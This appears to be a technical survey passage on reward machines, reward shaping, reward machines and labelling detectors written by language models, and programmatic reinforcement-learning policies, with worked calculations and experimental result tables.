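| Wander for one step, then break a decoration | 0 | 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Wander forever without coffee | 0 | 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 |
| Get coffee on step 2, deliver it on step 4 | 0.729 | 0.09 + 0 + 0.081 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.629 |

Shaping raises the return by exactly 0.9, whatever the agent does. As with any potential-based reward, the other terms cancel, leaving only the starting potential of −0.9, which is subtracted. If a broken decoration had a lower final potential than a delivery, the added return would depend on how the episode ended, and shaping could change which policy is best.

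Since all policies gain the same amount, any benefit must come from faster learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that, for a learner that stores its Q-values in a table, shaping is equivalent to adding the potentials to the starting Q-values. Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-value at 2 in their grid experiments so that untried actions would look attractive. Shaping the coffee task is therefore the same as starting the Q-values at 1.1 for states where the agent has no coffee and at 1 for states where it does. The reward from the task can never exceed 1, so the shaped learner has much smaller overestimates to correct. This suggests that a designer could get a similar gain by choosing lower starting values.

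### Experiments on grids

The office experiment had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four marked locations, all without breaking a decoration. The agent switched tasks after each episode. Across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned all four tasks optimally and far outperformed the cross-product baseline. HRM improved faster at first but settled on slightly longer routes. Shaping helped the baseline and CRM but made HRM worse under most settings, and Toro Icarte and colleagues were not sure why.

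In another 60 runs, the agent practiced only the hardest task, which was to deliver both items. CRM still did best, but by a smaller margin. Some of its advantage in the first experiment came from practicing several tasks at once, because each step also produced updates for the other tasks' machines.

HRM's longer routes can lower its score much more under discounted reward than under average reward per step, the measure used in these experiments. If the best route takes 100 steps and HRM's takes 104, HRM earns 0.96 of the best possible average reward per step, but only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of the best possible discounted reward with γ = 0.9.

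The second grid was the crafting game of Andreas and colleagues, with the same ten items. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed every ordering requirement that a task did not need. For example, the agent could get the iron for an axe at any time before using the toolshed. On ten random maps with six runs each, CRM and HRM beat the baseline by a much wider margin than in the office, because rewards were harder to find by chance. The experiment did not include the policy-sketch learner, so it shows how much using the machine's rules helps, but not how much a reward machine improves on a sketch.

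### Experiments with neural networks

In the "water world", the agent moves around a box in which colored balls bounce off the walls, and it has to touch certain balls in a given order. In two of the ten tasks, touching a ball of the wrong color ends the attempt. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the methods used neural networks instead of tables. When the agent learned all ten tasks, CRM performed best, and HRM again improved faster at first but reached a lower level. CRM also found better policies when the agent practiced only one of the stricter tasks. QRM did about as well as CRM with much smaller networks (64 units per layer instead of 1,024), but it needed a separate network for each machine state.

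Shaping lowered the performance of every method in the ten-task experiment. Camacho and colleagues had already found that shaping did not help QRM in the same environment, although it significantly improved results on both grids. This may be because a network's estimates usually start near zero rather than at 2. In the coffee example, breaking a decoration for 0.9 would then look better at first than carrying on for 0.09. This could have contributed to the drop in the two tasks with wrong colors, but the other eight have no such ending.

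*RECREG* (2026) also found problems with automaton-based shaping. In a grid world with safety rules, it tested potentials based on the distance between automaton states. Training became slightly unstable and ended with a worse policy for one learner, while an agent using another learned to stay safe but earned no reward.

A different potential may suit neural networks better. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) uses γ raised to the number of machine transitions left before the goal. The potential is 0.81 without coffee and 0.9 with it, so wandering now brings a small penalty of −0.081 or −0.09 per step. If the agent can make every machine transition reliably with a single action, the best action in each state has a value of zero. The paper argues that such values are easier for neural networks to learn. The coffee task does not meet the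 single-action condition, because the agent has to walk several steps between events.

The hardest tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that the agent controls by choosing the forces on its six joints. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It earned a reward of 1,000 per lap, minus a small penalty for using force. Because the penalty depends on the action, this task needs the full definition of a reward machine, not the simple one. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six, averaged over 20 runs. CRM learned to slow down before each point so that it could turn quickly. HRM's options ended at the points, so the robot arrived at full speed and ran past them.

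The cross-product baseline used DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained it for 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation, and it still did no better than random behavior on this task.

They then designed a task to suit HRM. The robot had to run past a series of markers and received the 1,000 points only when it reached the last one, F. CRM gained little from its imagined experiences, because none could include a reward until the robot reached F. HRM gave a bonus at every marker, and running straight ahead at full speed was close to the best plan overall. HRM reached F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and took about 120 steps in some runs.

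### The cost in computation

CRM makes an update for every machine state, and HRM for every edge, so both need more computation for each step of experience. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average running times without shaping, which itself made little difference:

| Experiment | Cross-product baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
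| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, back and forth | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, run to F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

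Running time rises most with the number of tasks, because the learner makes updates for all their machines at once. In the crafting game with ten tasks, CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline. The updates can run in parallel, and a graphics processor already ran some of them this way in the experiments with neural networks, so faster hardware would reduce the slowdown.

Whether CRM's extra computation is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to collect experience. Steps on a simulated office floor take almost no time, so a designer could let the baseline train for longer instead. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and wears out parts, so extra computation is usually the better choice. On the back-and-forth task, the baseline made no progress however long it ran, while CRM solved the task in less computing time than the baseline's ordinary training run.

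## Reward machines written by language models

The designer of a reward machine also has to write the labelling function that detects its events. For the coffee task, the reward machine is a table with six rows. The labelling function is just as short on a simulated floor, because the simulator stores the agent's square as a variable. A robot with a camera has no such variable, so its labelling function must detect from an image whether the robot has reached the coffee machine. Researchers call this link between a symbol and what the agent perceives "grounding".

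Language models can now write the machine from a sentence or two of English. Grounding has been harder to automate.

### Goals and reward code from language models

Researchers first used language models to supply rewards without reward machines. *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems. ELLM (2023) prompts a language model in each state for goals that might be useful there, and rewards the agent for reaching them. In Eureka (2023), a language model reads the environment's source code, writes a reward function as a program, and improves it by evolutionary search. MaestroMotif (2024) uses a language model's feedback to design rewards for skills that a person has defined.

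Castanyer and colleagues object that such methods usually produce an opaque reward rather than a structured description of the task. The objection is true of Motif, whose reward is a trained network, but less so of Eureka, whose reward is readable code. ELLM differs more clearly from a reward machine, because its goals depend on the current state rather than on a record of which stages are complete.

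### A machine, its detectors and its instructions

In ARM-FM, language models write the whole reward machine. A generator model drafts it from a description of the task and an image of the environment. A critic model checks the draft for missing events, unreachable states and rewards an agent could exploit, and the generator revises it over several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round. The models then write a Python function to detect each event and an English instruction for each machine state.

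In the grid game DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The generated machine is:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Has key | Has key | 0.2 |
| Has key | Door open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Has key | No longer has key | No key | −0.2 |
| Door open | At goal | End | 1.0 |

Dropping the key costs as much as picking it up earns, so the agent gains almost nothing by doing both repeatedly.

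The key detector is one line of Python that reads a variable inside the game to check whether the agent is carrying a key. The door detector searches every square of the map. The prompt lists the variables and object properties that the detectors may use. ARM-FM therefore needs an environment that exposes its internal state and a person who describes that state to the language model. Castanyer and colleagues note that a detector could instead query another model, but they used code in all their experiments.

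The agent's policy receives the environment state and an embedding of the current instruction, which is a list of numbers computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so practice with one key can help with the other. In a policy sketch, by contrast, learning carries over between subtasks only if they have the same name.

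### Results with generated machines

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the reward machines for most of the experiments. On DoorKey, a deep Q-network with the machine earned more reward than the same kind of network without it, one with a curiosity bonus, or a language model that chose actions directly. On three longer grid tasks with keys, doors and obstacles, only the agent with the machine made progress, and it earned nearly the maximum reward.

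In a three-dimensional world modeled on Minecraft, the agent had to mine a diamond, which first requires wood, stone and iron. The environment gave a reward only for the diamond. The language model identified the stages without human help and generated a machine that added a reward for each material. With this machine, the agent learned the whole sequence, while the same learner without it made minimal progress.

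Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, normally comes with detailed hand-written rewards. Castanyer and colleagues replaced these with a single reward for success. Adding rewards from a generated reward machine raised the success rate on most of the five tasks they tried. They did not compare the machine with the original rewards, so the result does not show that a generated machine can replace careful reward engineering. They also did not compare generated machines with hand-written ones in the grid games.

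Another experiment separated the effects of the rewards and the instructions by training single agents on one, three, five or ten tasks in another grid world, XLand-MiniGrid. Agents with neither failed as the number of tasks grew, and agents with only the instruction embeddings also declined quickly. Agents with only the machine's rewards learned several tasks but struggled because they could not tell which subtask was active. Only agents with both still performed well on ten tasks.

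An agent trained on two tasks also solved a third without further training. The third task had a new reward machine, but its instructions resembled ones the agent had practiced. The demonstration covers only one combination, so it doesn't show how often such transfer works.

People had to correct some of the machines. In one game, the first machine had no transition for dropping the key. In another, the machine gave too few rewards until a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors and entering new rooms. In Meta-World, robots learned to grasp the object and then stop, so a person rescaled the rewards.

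The rescaled Meta-World machine still contains a loop that earns the robot a positive total reward. Castanyer and colleagues argue that a generated machine leaves the best policy unchanged if it has no such loop and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect earlier. They state that all their machines meet the condition on loops, but in this one the robot earns 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, and loses only 0.40 for dropping it, which returns the machine to its first state. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping earns 0.20, so eight rounds earn more than the 1.50 for finishing the task (before discounting). The mistake could come from the language model or from the person who adjusted the numbers.

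### Detectors trained on labelled recordings

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train the detectors instead of programming them. They start with recordings of an agent's behavior, labelled at each step with the propositions that are true. In their experiments a hand-written function produced the labels, but human annotators could do it instead. A classifier learns to predict these labels and then serves as the labelling function for any reward machine that uses the same propositions.

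The agent also needs guidance between events, because it may never open a drawer by chance. Li and colleagues use the same recordings to learn one value function for each proposition and another for its negation. Each function estimates how close the agent is to making its statement true. The researchers take the smaller of the two values for a condition "A and B" and the larger for "A or B", and turn these estimates into shaping rewards.

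These rules are only approximate. Suppose γ is 0.97, the nearest red object is four steps away, and the nearest triangle is two steps away. The value for "red" is 0.97³, or about 0.91, and the value for "triangle" is 0.97, so the estimate for "red and triangle" is the smaller of the two, 0.91. If the nearest red object is a circle and the only red triangle is nine steps away, the true value is 0.97⁸, or about 0.78. Li and colleagues also left the discount out of the shaping formula. This worked much better in their tests, but it removes the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

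They tested the method in GeoGrid, an 8-by-8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colors, and with a simulated robot arm that can open two drawers and lift three boxes. The grid recordings showed random movement. For the robot, people steered the arm through 350 recordings, handling at most one box in each. The trained robot still learned to pick up all three boxes in order. It also held up the red box for 1,538 steps on average, compared with 736 in the best recording. Without the estimates of progress, the robot scored zero on all three of its tasks.

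For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network on the same recordings to predict the rewards of whole tasks directly. Agents that learned from its predictions scored zero or less on all seven grid and robot tasks. On the robot tasks, the agents earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward under the true labels.

### Labels from a vision-language model

In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, does most of the labelling by answering questions about recorded images, such as whether a drawer is open. A smaller network then learns to reproduce the answers, because querying the large model at every training step would be impractical.

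The answers are sometimes wrong, and a single false report can move the machine to a later state, where it stays. Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured this by adding artificial errors to correct GeoGrid labels. When they flipped each label with a probability of only 2%, the machine ended up in the wrong state in 46% of episodes on one task. RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief b(u), the probability that the machine should be in state u, and updates it after each report:

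new b(u′) ∝ Σ b(u) · P(L | u) · P(report | L)

The sum runs over every earlier state u and every set L of true propositions that would move the machine from u to u′. P(L | u) is how likely L is in state u before taking the report into account. P(report | L) depends on how often the detector misses something true or reports something false. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

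Parac, Ardon and colleagues work through an example in GeoGrid, where the task is to reach a red object. Of the 64 squares, 58 are empty and six hold one object each. The detector notices a true proposition with probability 0.9 and falsely reports an untrue one with probability 0.05. The agent has not yet reached a red object, and the detector now reports "red" but no shape. The possible explanations are:

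| What is in the square | Probability before the report | Probability of this report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.0407 | 0.0369 |
| A red object | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.0772 | 0.0024 |
| An object of another color | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² = 0.0005 | 0.00003 |

The probability that the agent has reached a red object is 0.0024 divided by the sum of the products, or about 6%. A reward machine that changed state on the report alone would already have ended the task. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the same calculation gives 84%, because two false reports at once are unlikely.

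The policy receives these probabilities in place of a single machine state. The reward is the change in the expected total reward so far. If finishing the task gives a reward of 1, the agent receives 0.06 for the doubtful report and 0.84 for the convincing one.

### Success with correct machines and imperfect labels

The main experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without practicing further. They covered GeoGrid, a simulated robot arm, and a 3D room that the agent sees in first person. Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared RM-VLM with imitation of the recordings and with two methods that give the vision-language model the whole task description. One of these scores progress, and the other judges whether the task is complete. The last column shows RM-VLM with true labels in place of the model's answers:

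| Task | Imitation | Progress score | Success judgment | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three triangles in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: the same, repeatedly | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: all objects, colors in order | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grid: three colors, no triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
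| Robot: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot: cube into drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot: cube into drawer, open window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Room: three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Room: all objects, colors in order | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Room: three balls, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
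| Room: ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The numbers are success rates, except that the repeated task counts completed cycles relative to the agent with true labels.

Experts wrote the machine, propositions and prior probabilities used by every RM-VLM policy in the table. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested separately whether a language model could produce these. The table therefore shows how well a vision-language model can ground a correct machine, but not how often the whole process works when it starts from an English sentence.

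Much of the advantage over whole-task scoring probably comes from memory of which steps are done. For the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured the correlation between the progress scores and the true order of steps on successful runs. It was 0.54 when the model scored the whole task and 0.99 when it scored each half separately. Splitting an unordered task, "reach red or a triangle", barely changed the correlation (0.93 before and 0.94 after).

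Label errors caused the low score for closing and locking the drawer and window. With true labels, success rose from 0.53 to 0.97. The vision-language model correctly judged whether the drawer was open in 75% of images and whether the window was open in 59%. Always answering "not open" for the window would have been right 64% of the time. A different offline learning method reached 0.92 with the model's labels, though it did worse than the first method on the two cube tasks. The harm from label errors therefore also depends on the learning method.

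Keeping probabilities was not enough by itself to handle these errors. On the task of opening the drawer and window, an agent that trusted every label succeeded 59% of the time, and one with a simpler belief that did not account for which events can occur together succeeded 49% of the time. The full method reached 98%. It used prior probabilities for each machine state, and machines with extra states for facts such as "the drawer is unlocked", so that a false report of an open drawer could not count while the drawer was locked. A person or a model has to write this additional task structure.

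### Machines learned from unreliable events

An agent can also learn the reward machine from its own experience. Earlier methods looked for the smallest machine that explained every recorded episode, so they fail if some of the recorded events never happened. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method designed to handle such errors.

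Even a good detector produces many false reports of rare events. On an office floor with 108 squares and two coffee machines, suppose the detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not the agent is at a machine. When it reports coffee, the probability that the agent is really there is

(0.99 × 2/108) ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to draw ten possible versions of each recorded episode. A logic-based search then looks for a short machine that explains as many versions as possible, with a penalty for each one it fails to explain. If the episode outcomes inferred from the machine often differ from the actual outcomes, the agent learns a new machine and starts learning its policy again. The method assumes the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success, failure or neither.

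In the main tests, only the detectors for the first event or events of each task were unreliable. On the coffee task and on a task with both coffee and mail, Prob-IRM eventually did about as well as an agent with a hand-written machine, even when 20% of reports were wrong. An earlier method that trusted every report did well with perfect detectors but much worse with unreliable ones. A network with memory but no machine never solved either task consistently. With 20% errors, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, but it did worse with four and mostly failed with five, because few recordings of long tasks are free of mistakes.

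When all three detectors for the coffee task were unreliable, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, false reports gradually built up the belief that the task was over, which ended episodes too early. This belief built up more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best choice when detectors are poor.

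Parac and colleagues also describe a weakness in the belief update, which treats every report as new evidence even when the agent stays in the same square and the detector repeats the same mistake. In the coffee example, one report gives a belief of 0.65 that the agent has coffee, and two more reports from the same square raise it to about 0.96.

### Errors in the machine and errors in its grounding

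Language models rarely write incorrect reward machines when the task description is clear. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 to write machines for four GeoGrid tasks, five times per task. Both models were right every time on three of the tasks. The fourth requires visiting all six objects with the colors in order, and the correct machine has 10 states and 18 transitions. GPT-4o failed by one transition in all five attempts, while o3 succeeded every time.

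In a larger test, Parac, Ardon and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B, an open-weights model, write reward machines for the 12 tasks in the table above, ten times each. When the model chose its own propositions, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to the expert versions. The other six were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two transitions that applied at once. When the model received the experts' propositions, all 120 machines were correct.

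These results come from the most reliable method in this experiment, which was to ask the language model for a separate small machine for each independent part of the task and combine the machines with ordinary code. When the prompt asked for one machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 were correct, even with the experts' propositions. The model failed every time on three robot tasks whose parts can be done in several orders.

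Castanyer and colleagues tested open models of several sizes on 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models wrote correct machines and detectors much more often. Some models had uneven skills, such as Mistral-Small, which was better at the structure of the machine than at the code for the detectors. Another language model graded the answers, so the scores depend on its judgment.

The task descriptions in these tests were precise, and each had a known correct machine. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well language models would handle vague requests, for which a well-formed machine could still describe the wrong task.

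Errors in grounding were more common in RM-VLM and varied by proposition. The same vision-language model was right about the window in 59% of images and about whether the cube was in the drawer in 99%. A language model that chooses its own propositions can also choose ones that are hard to see. In GeoGrid, for example, Gemma named the six objects separately, while the experts used three colors and two shapes. Parac, Ardon and colleagues did not train policies with the generated propositions, so the accuracy of labels for them is unknown.

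RM-VLM also requires estimates of how often its detector makes each kind of mistake, and these require some recordings with true labels. The estimates can be rough if errors are rare. On one GeoGrid task with artificial errors in 2% of labels, assuming twice the true error rate lowered success from 0.79 to 0.77. With errors in 5% of labels, the same overestimate lowered success from 0.52 to zero.

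## Policies found by searching a small programming language

A reward machine gives structure to the reward and leaves the policy to a table or a neural network. A designer can instead give structure to the policy, by choosing the language in which it has to be written. The agent then learns a programmatic policy, which is a program with no table or network inside it. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic form of this problem. The designer writes a program sketch, a restricted grammar that fixes which programs may serve as policies, and the learner looks for the permitted program with the highest expected return. (A program sketch is not the same as a policy sketch.)

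### A grammar for driving a car

Their main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the car's acceleration and steering. Verma, Murali and colleagues expected that PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering, would drive well. A PID controller picks a target for one sensor, calls the gap between target and reading the error, and computes

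action = c₁ · (current error) + c₂ · (sum of recent errors) + c₃ · (latest change in the error)

Their sketch permits any program that switches between such controllers with if-then-else statements, whose conditions compare weighted sums of sensor readings with zero. The search has to find the sensors, the constants and the conditions. For the track Aalborg it found this acceleration policy, shown here in simpler notation:

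```
if   0.001 - position > 0  and  0.001 + position > 0
then 3.97*(0.44 - rpm) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - rpm) + 48.79*(last_rpm - rpm)
else 3.97*(0.40 - rpm) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - rpm) + 48.79*(last_rpm - rpm)
```

The position is zero on the track's center line, so the condition in the first line is true only when the car is almost exactly centered. The second line then adjusts the engine speed toward 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the third line does the same with a lower target of 0.40. The sums run over the last five readings.

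Suppose the engine speed has been 0.42 for five readings. On the center line, the policy outputs 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08, and the car speeds up. Off the line, it outputs −0.08 and the car slows down. The last term damps sudden changes. If the engine speed jumps from 0.42 to 0.43 on the center line, that term contributes −0.49, and the policy eases off even though engine speed is still below its target.

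The condition matters little. When the grammar did not allow if-statements, the search found a program that took 2:45 per lap on Aalborg instead of 2:39. On an easier track, G-Track-1, the two lap times were practically the same.

### Searching for a program that imitates a network

Such a program is hard to find by making a small change, driving a lap, and keeping the change if the reward rises. The reward sums up thousands of decisions and varies irregularly from one program to the next. A slightly different constant can make the car hit a wall, and the low score does not show which decision was wrong. The learner also cannot follow a gradient from one program structure to another.

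Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), the method of Verma and colleagues, therefore gives the search an easier target. It first trains a neural network to drive by ordinary deep reinforcement learning. It then looks for the program e that minimizes

Σ ‖ e(h) − network(h) ‖

where the sum runs over a set of recorded situations h. Each situation now provides its own correction, because the network's action shows what the program should have done there.

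The search starts from the best of several programs that imitate the network closely. In each round it replaces the constants with blanks, deletes some parts and generates replacements from the grammar, trying shorter versions first. Bayesian optimization chooses values for the blanks. It builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the constants and uses it to decide which values to try next.

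The network drives well, however, so its recorded laps never show the car pointing at a wall and contain no examples of how to recover. NDPS therefore lets the current program drive a lap, records the action the network would have taken in each situation that arose, and adds these examples to the set. It stops when a new round no longer raises the reward.

Removing any of the main ingredients did serious damage:

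| Method | Lap time on G-Track-1 | Lap time on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Without a network to imitate | 2:07 | None within 12 hours |
| Without the added situations | None within 12 hours | None within 12 hours |
| Without the sketch | None within 12 hours | None within 12 hours |

The sketch was necessary because almost no program drawn from the full language can complete a lap. Even with the sketch, the program's laps on Aalborg took 45% longer than the network's.

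Part of that loss arises because the network is trained without regard to what the grammar can express, so even the best imitation may be poor. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with PROPEL, which starts from a program π and trains a network f to add corrections to it. The car follows π(s) + λf(s), with a small λ that keeps the mixture close to the program. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates the mixture, and repeats both steps.

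Over 25 runs per track, PROPEL had a median lap of 147 seconds on Aalborg, compared with 163 for NDPS, and crashed in 12% of runs, compared with 40%. On Alpine-2, PROPEL crashed in 16% of runs and NDPS in 92%. The gain in safety came from PROPEL's starting point as well as the alternation. It started from a simple hand-written controller that was very slow (244 seconds on Aalborg) but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

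### Programs with loops

The driving programs run once per time step and have no memory beyond a few recent readings. Some tasks call for repeated behavior, such as working a car out of a tight parking space. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) learned state-machine policies for such tasks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on that work. In one state, the car moves forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front. In the next, it reverses to the right. It alternates between the two until it has cleared the car in front and can straighten up. Each state fixes an action, whereas the states of a reward machine are used to determine rewards. To learn the machine, a "teacher" finds good action sequences that a small machine could produce, and a "student" fits a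 machine to them.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a richer language with `while`, `repeat` and nested conditions. Programs in this language control Karel, a robot on a grid that can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. Karel senses only whether the squares ahead, left and right are clear and whether it is standing on a marker.

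LEAPS does not need an existing neural policy to imitate. It generates 50,000 random programs and uses most of them to train an encoder that turns a program into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into a program. Extra training terms give similar lists to programs that behave alike, even if their text differs. For a new task, LEAPS samples many lists, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and samples again around the lists that earned the most reward.

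LEAPS solved a stair-climbing task and a small maze completely, and did better than the neural networks on three of the other four tasks. The exception was Harvester, in which Karel has to collect a marker from every square. LEAPS scored 0.45, compared with 0.90 for a network given the whole grid. A program for Harvester is longer and more complex than most of the random ones, so the decoder was trained on few programs like it.

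*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) reports that simple hill climbing on the programs themselves did significantly better than searching the learned spaces and was less likely to get stuck. Hill climbing replaces a random part of a program with a new random part that the grammar allows, and keeps the new program if it gets more reward.

### Starting the search from a language model's programs

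Hill climbing in Karel still took tens of millions of program runs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this number by starting the search from programs that GPT-4 wrote from a description of the task. GPT-4 had seen much more Python than Karel code, so in the paper's system, LLM-GS, it writes Python restricted to Karel's commands, which is then converted to Karel. For the stair-climbing task, 89% of the resulting programs could run, compared with 45% when GPT-4 wrote Karel code directly.

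The search then tries k changed versions of a program at a time, raising k from 32 to 2,048 as it uses up its budget. k rises evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it is 256 at the midpoint. The search starts with a small k because a good first draft should need only small repairs, and a wide search is worth the extra computation only if those fail.

The clearest gain came on DoorKey, where Karel must pick up a marker in one room to open the way to a second room, then put a marker on the goal. Most earlier methods stalled at about half the full reward, even after a million program evaluations. GPT-4's drafts also started at about half, because they had the right two stages but navigated badly. The search repaired the navigation and solved the task within about 500,000 evaluations. Each evaluation covers 32 starting positions, so the search still needed up to 16 million attempts at the task.

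GPT-4 could not do the repairs alone. When Liu and colleagues gave it the rewards or a trace of what its program had done and asked for revisions, the programs stopped improving after about two rounds. The experiments used a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, so they are little evidence about the coding agents that now write whole controllers.

### Gradients and direct search in 2026

Another way to search is to use policy gradients. π-PRL, a 2022 method, trains a weighted mixture of programs of different lengths, in which each condition assigns probabilities to its branches instead of strictly selecting one. This lets policy gradients adjust everything in the mixture. Halfway through training, the method keeps only the most likely program and trains it for the remaining half.

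Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, show how much the deletion can cost. On a maze task for a simulated walking robot, the mixture earned 363. The extracted program earned −506, and further training raised it only to −224. Their method adds a penalty during training for uncertainty about the program's structure, measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

where p(d) is the weight of the program of length d. If two lengths have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67, and extraction deletes 40% of the policy. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, H is 0.06, and extraction deletes only 1%. In general the deleted weight can never exceed H, so a small H also limits the loss of reward. The penalty must not act too early, or training settles on a poor program before it has tried others, so DiPRL adjusts its strength automatically.

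DiPRL's final program scored 220 on the maze task, far better than −224 but below the soft mixture's 363, so settling on one program still lowered the score. The results are averages of three runs. DiPRL's language has no loops, and Hu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the programs easy to understand.

In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), the same three researchers, Hu, Zhang and Baier, returned to direct search on reward, without gradients or a network to imitate. They applied it to job-shop scheduling, where it works. Each job is a sequence of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules such as "shortest operation first". The researchers' method, ProRL, searches for a program, called a policy, that chooses among five such rules at each step, using weighted sums of five facts such as the share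 of machines that are free. ProRL changes the program's structure at random and tunes the weights of each version by Bayesian optimization.

The table gives the average excess over the best known finishing time for two sets of standard problems:

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single rule for each problem | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| Neural network choosing among the rules | 17.0% | 7.1% |
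| ProRL, 100 practice schedules | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| ProRL, 10,000 practice schedules | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Conventional solver, one hour | 0.02% | 3.9% |

Direct search probably succeeds here because every program the language allows is at least a tolerable scheduler, so no change to a program can produce anything like a crash. ProRL trains a new program for each problem, so these figures do not show whether a program works on problems it was not trained on. The conventional solver was also better on 15 of the 16 problem sets in the main comparison, all but the largest.

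### What the language leaves out

A search can find only policies that its grammar can express. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, describe designing a language as a compromise between including the best policies and keeping programs simple enough to read, check and learn. They studied maps divided into regions that each allow movement only in certain directions. A language with one fixed direction per region can miss the shortest path, which on one of their maps crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left. Their own language consists of loops of the form "follow these moves until you reach this edge". They proved that it contains an optimal program for every such map on which the target can be reached, and gave an upper bound on the program's size.

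### Do programs generalize better than networks?

Researchers have argued that programs cope better than neural networks with situations outside their training. The first evidence came from TORCS, where the NDPS programs finished races on all four tracks they had not seen in training, while the network crashed on every one. The PROPEL experiments tested 20 pairs of training and test tracks. Programs finished a lap in at least half their runs on 10 of the pairs, and networks did so on 2. In Karel, LEAPS programs for the stairs and the maze also worked perfectly on grids of 100 by 100 squares, where the networks scored close to zero.

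Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that these comparisons had varied more than the form of the policy. The driving programs were slower than the network, and a slow car copes better with an unfamiliar sharp turn. To test this, they trained networks with a more cautious reward. The reward at each step is

β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the center line. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5. For a car that points straight ahead at d = 0.6, the reward changes from 0.4V to −0.1V, so driving faster there now costs reward instead of earning it.

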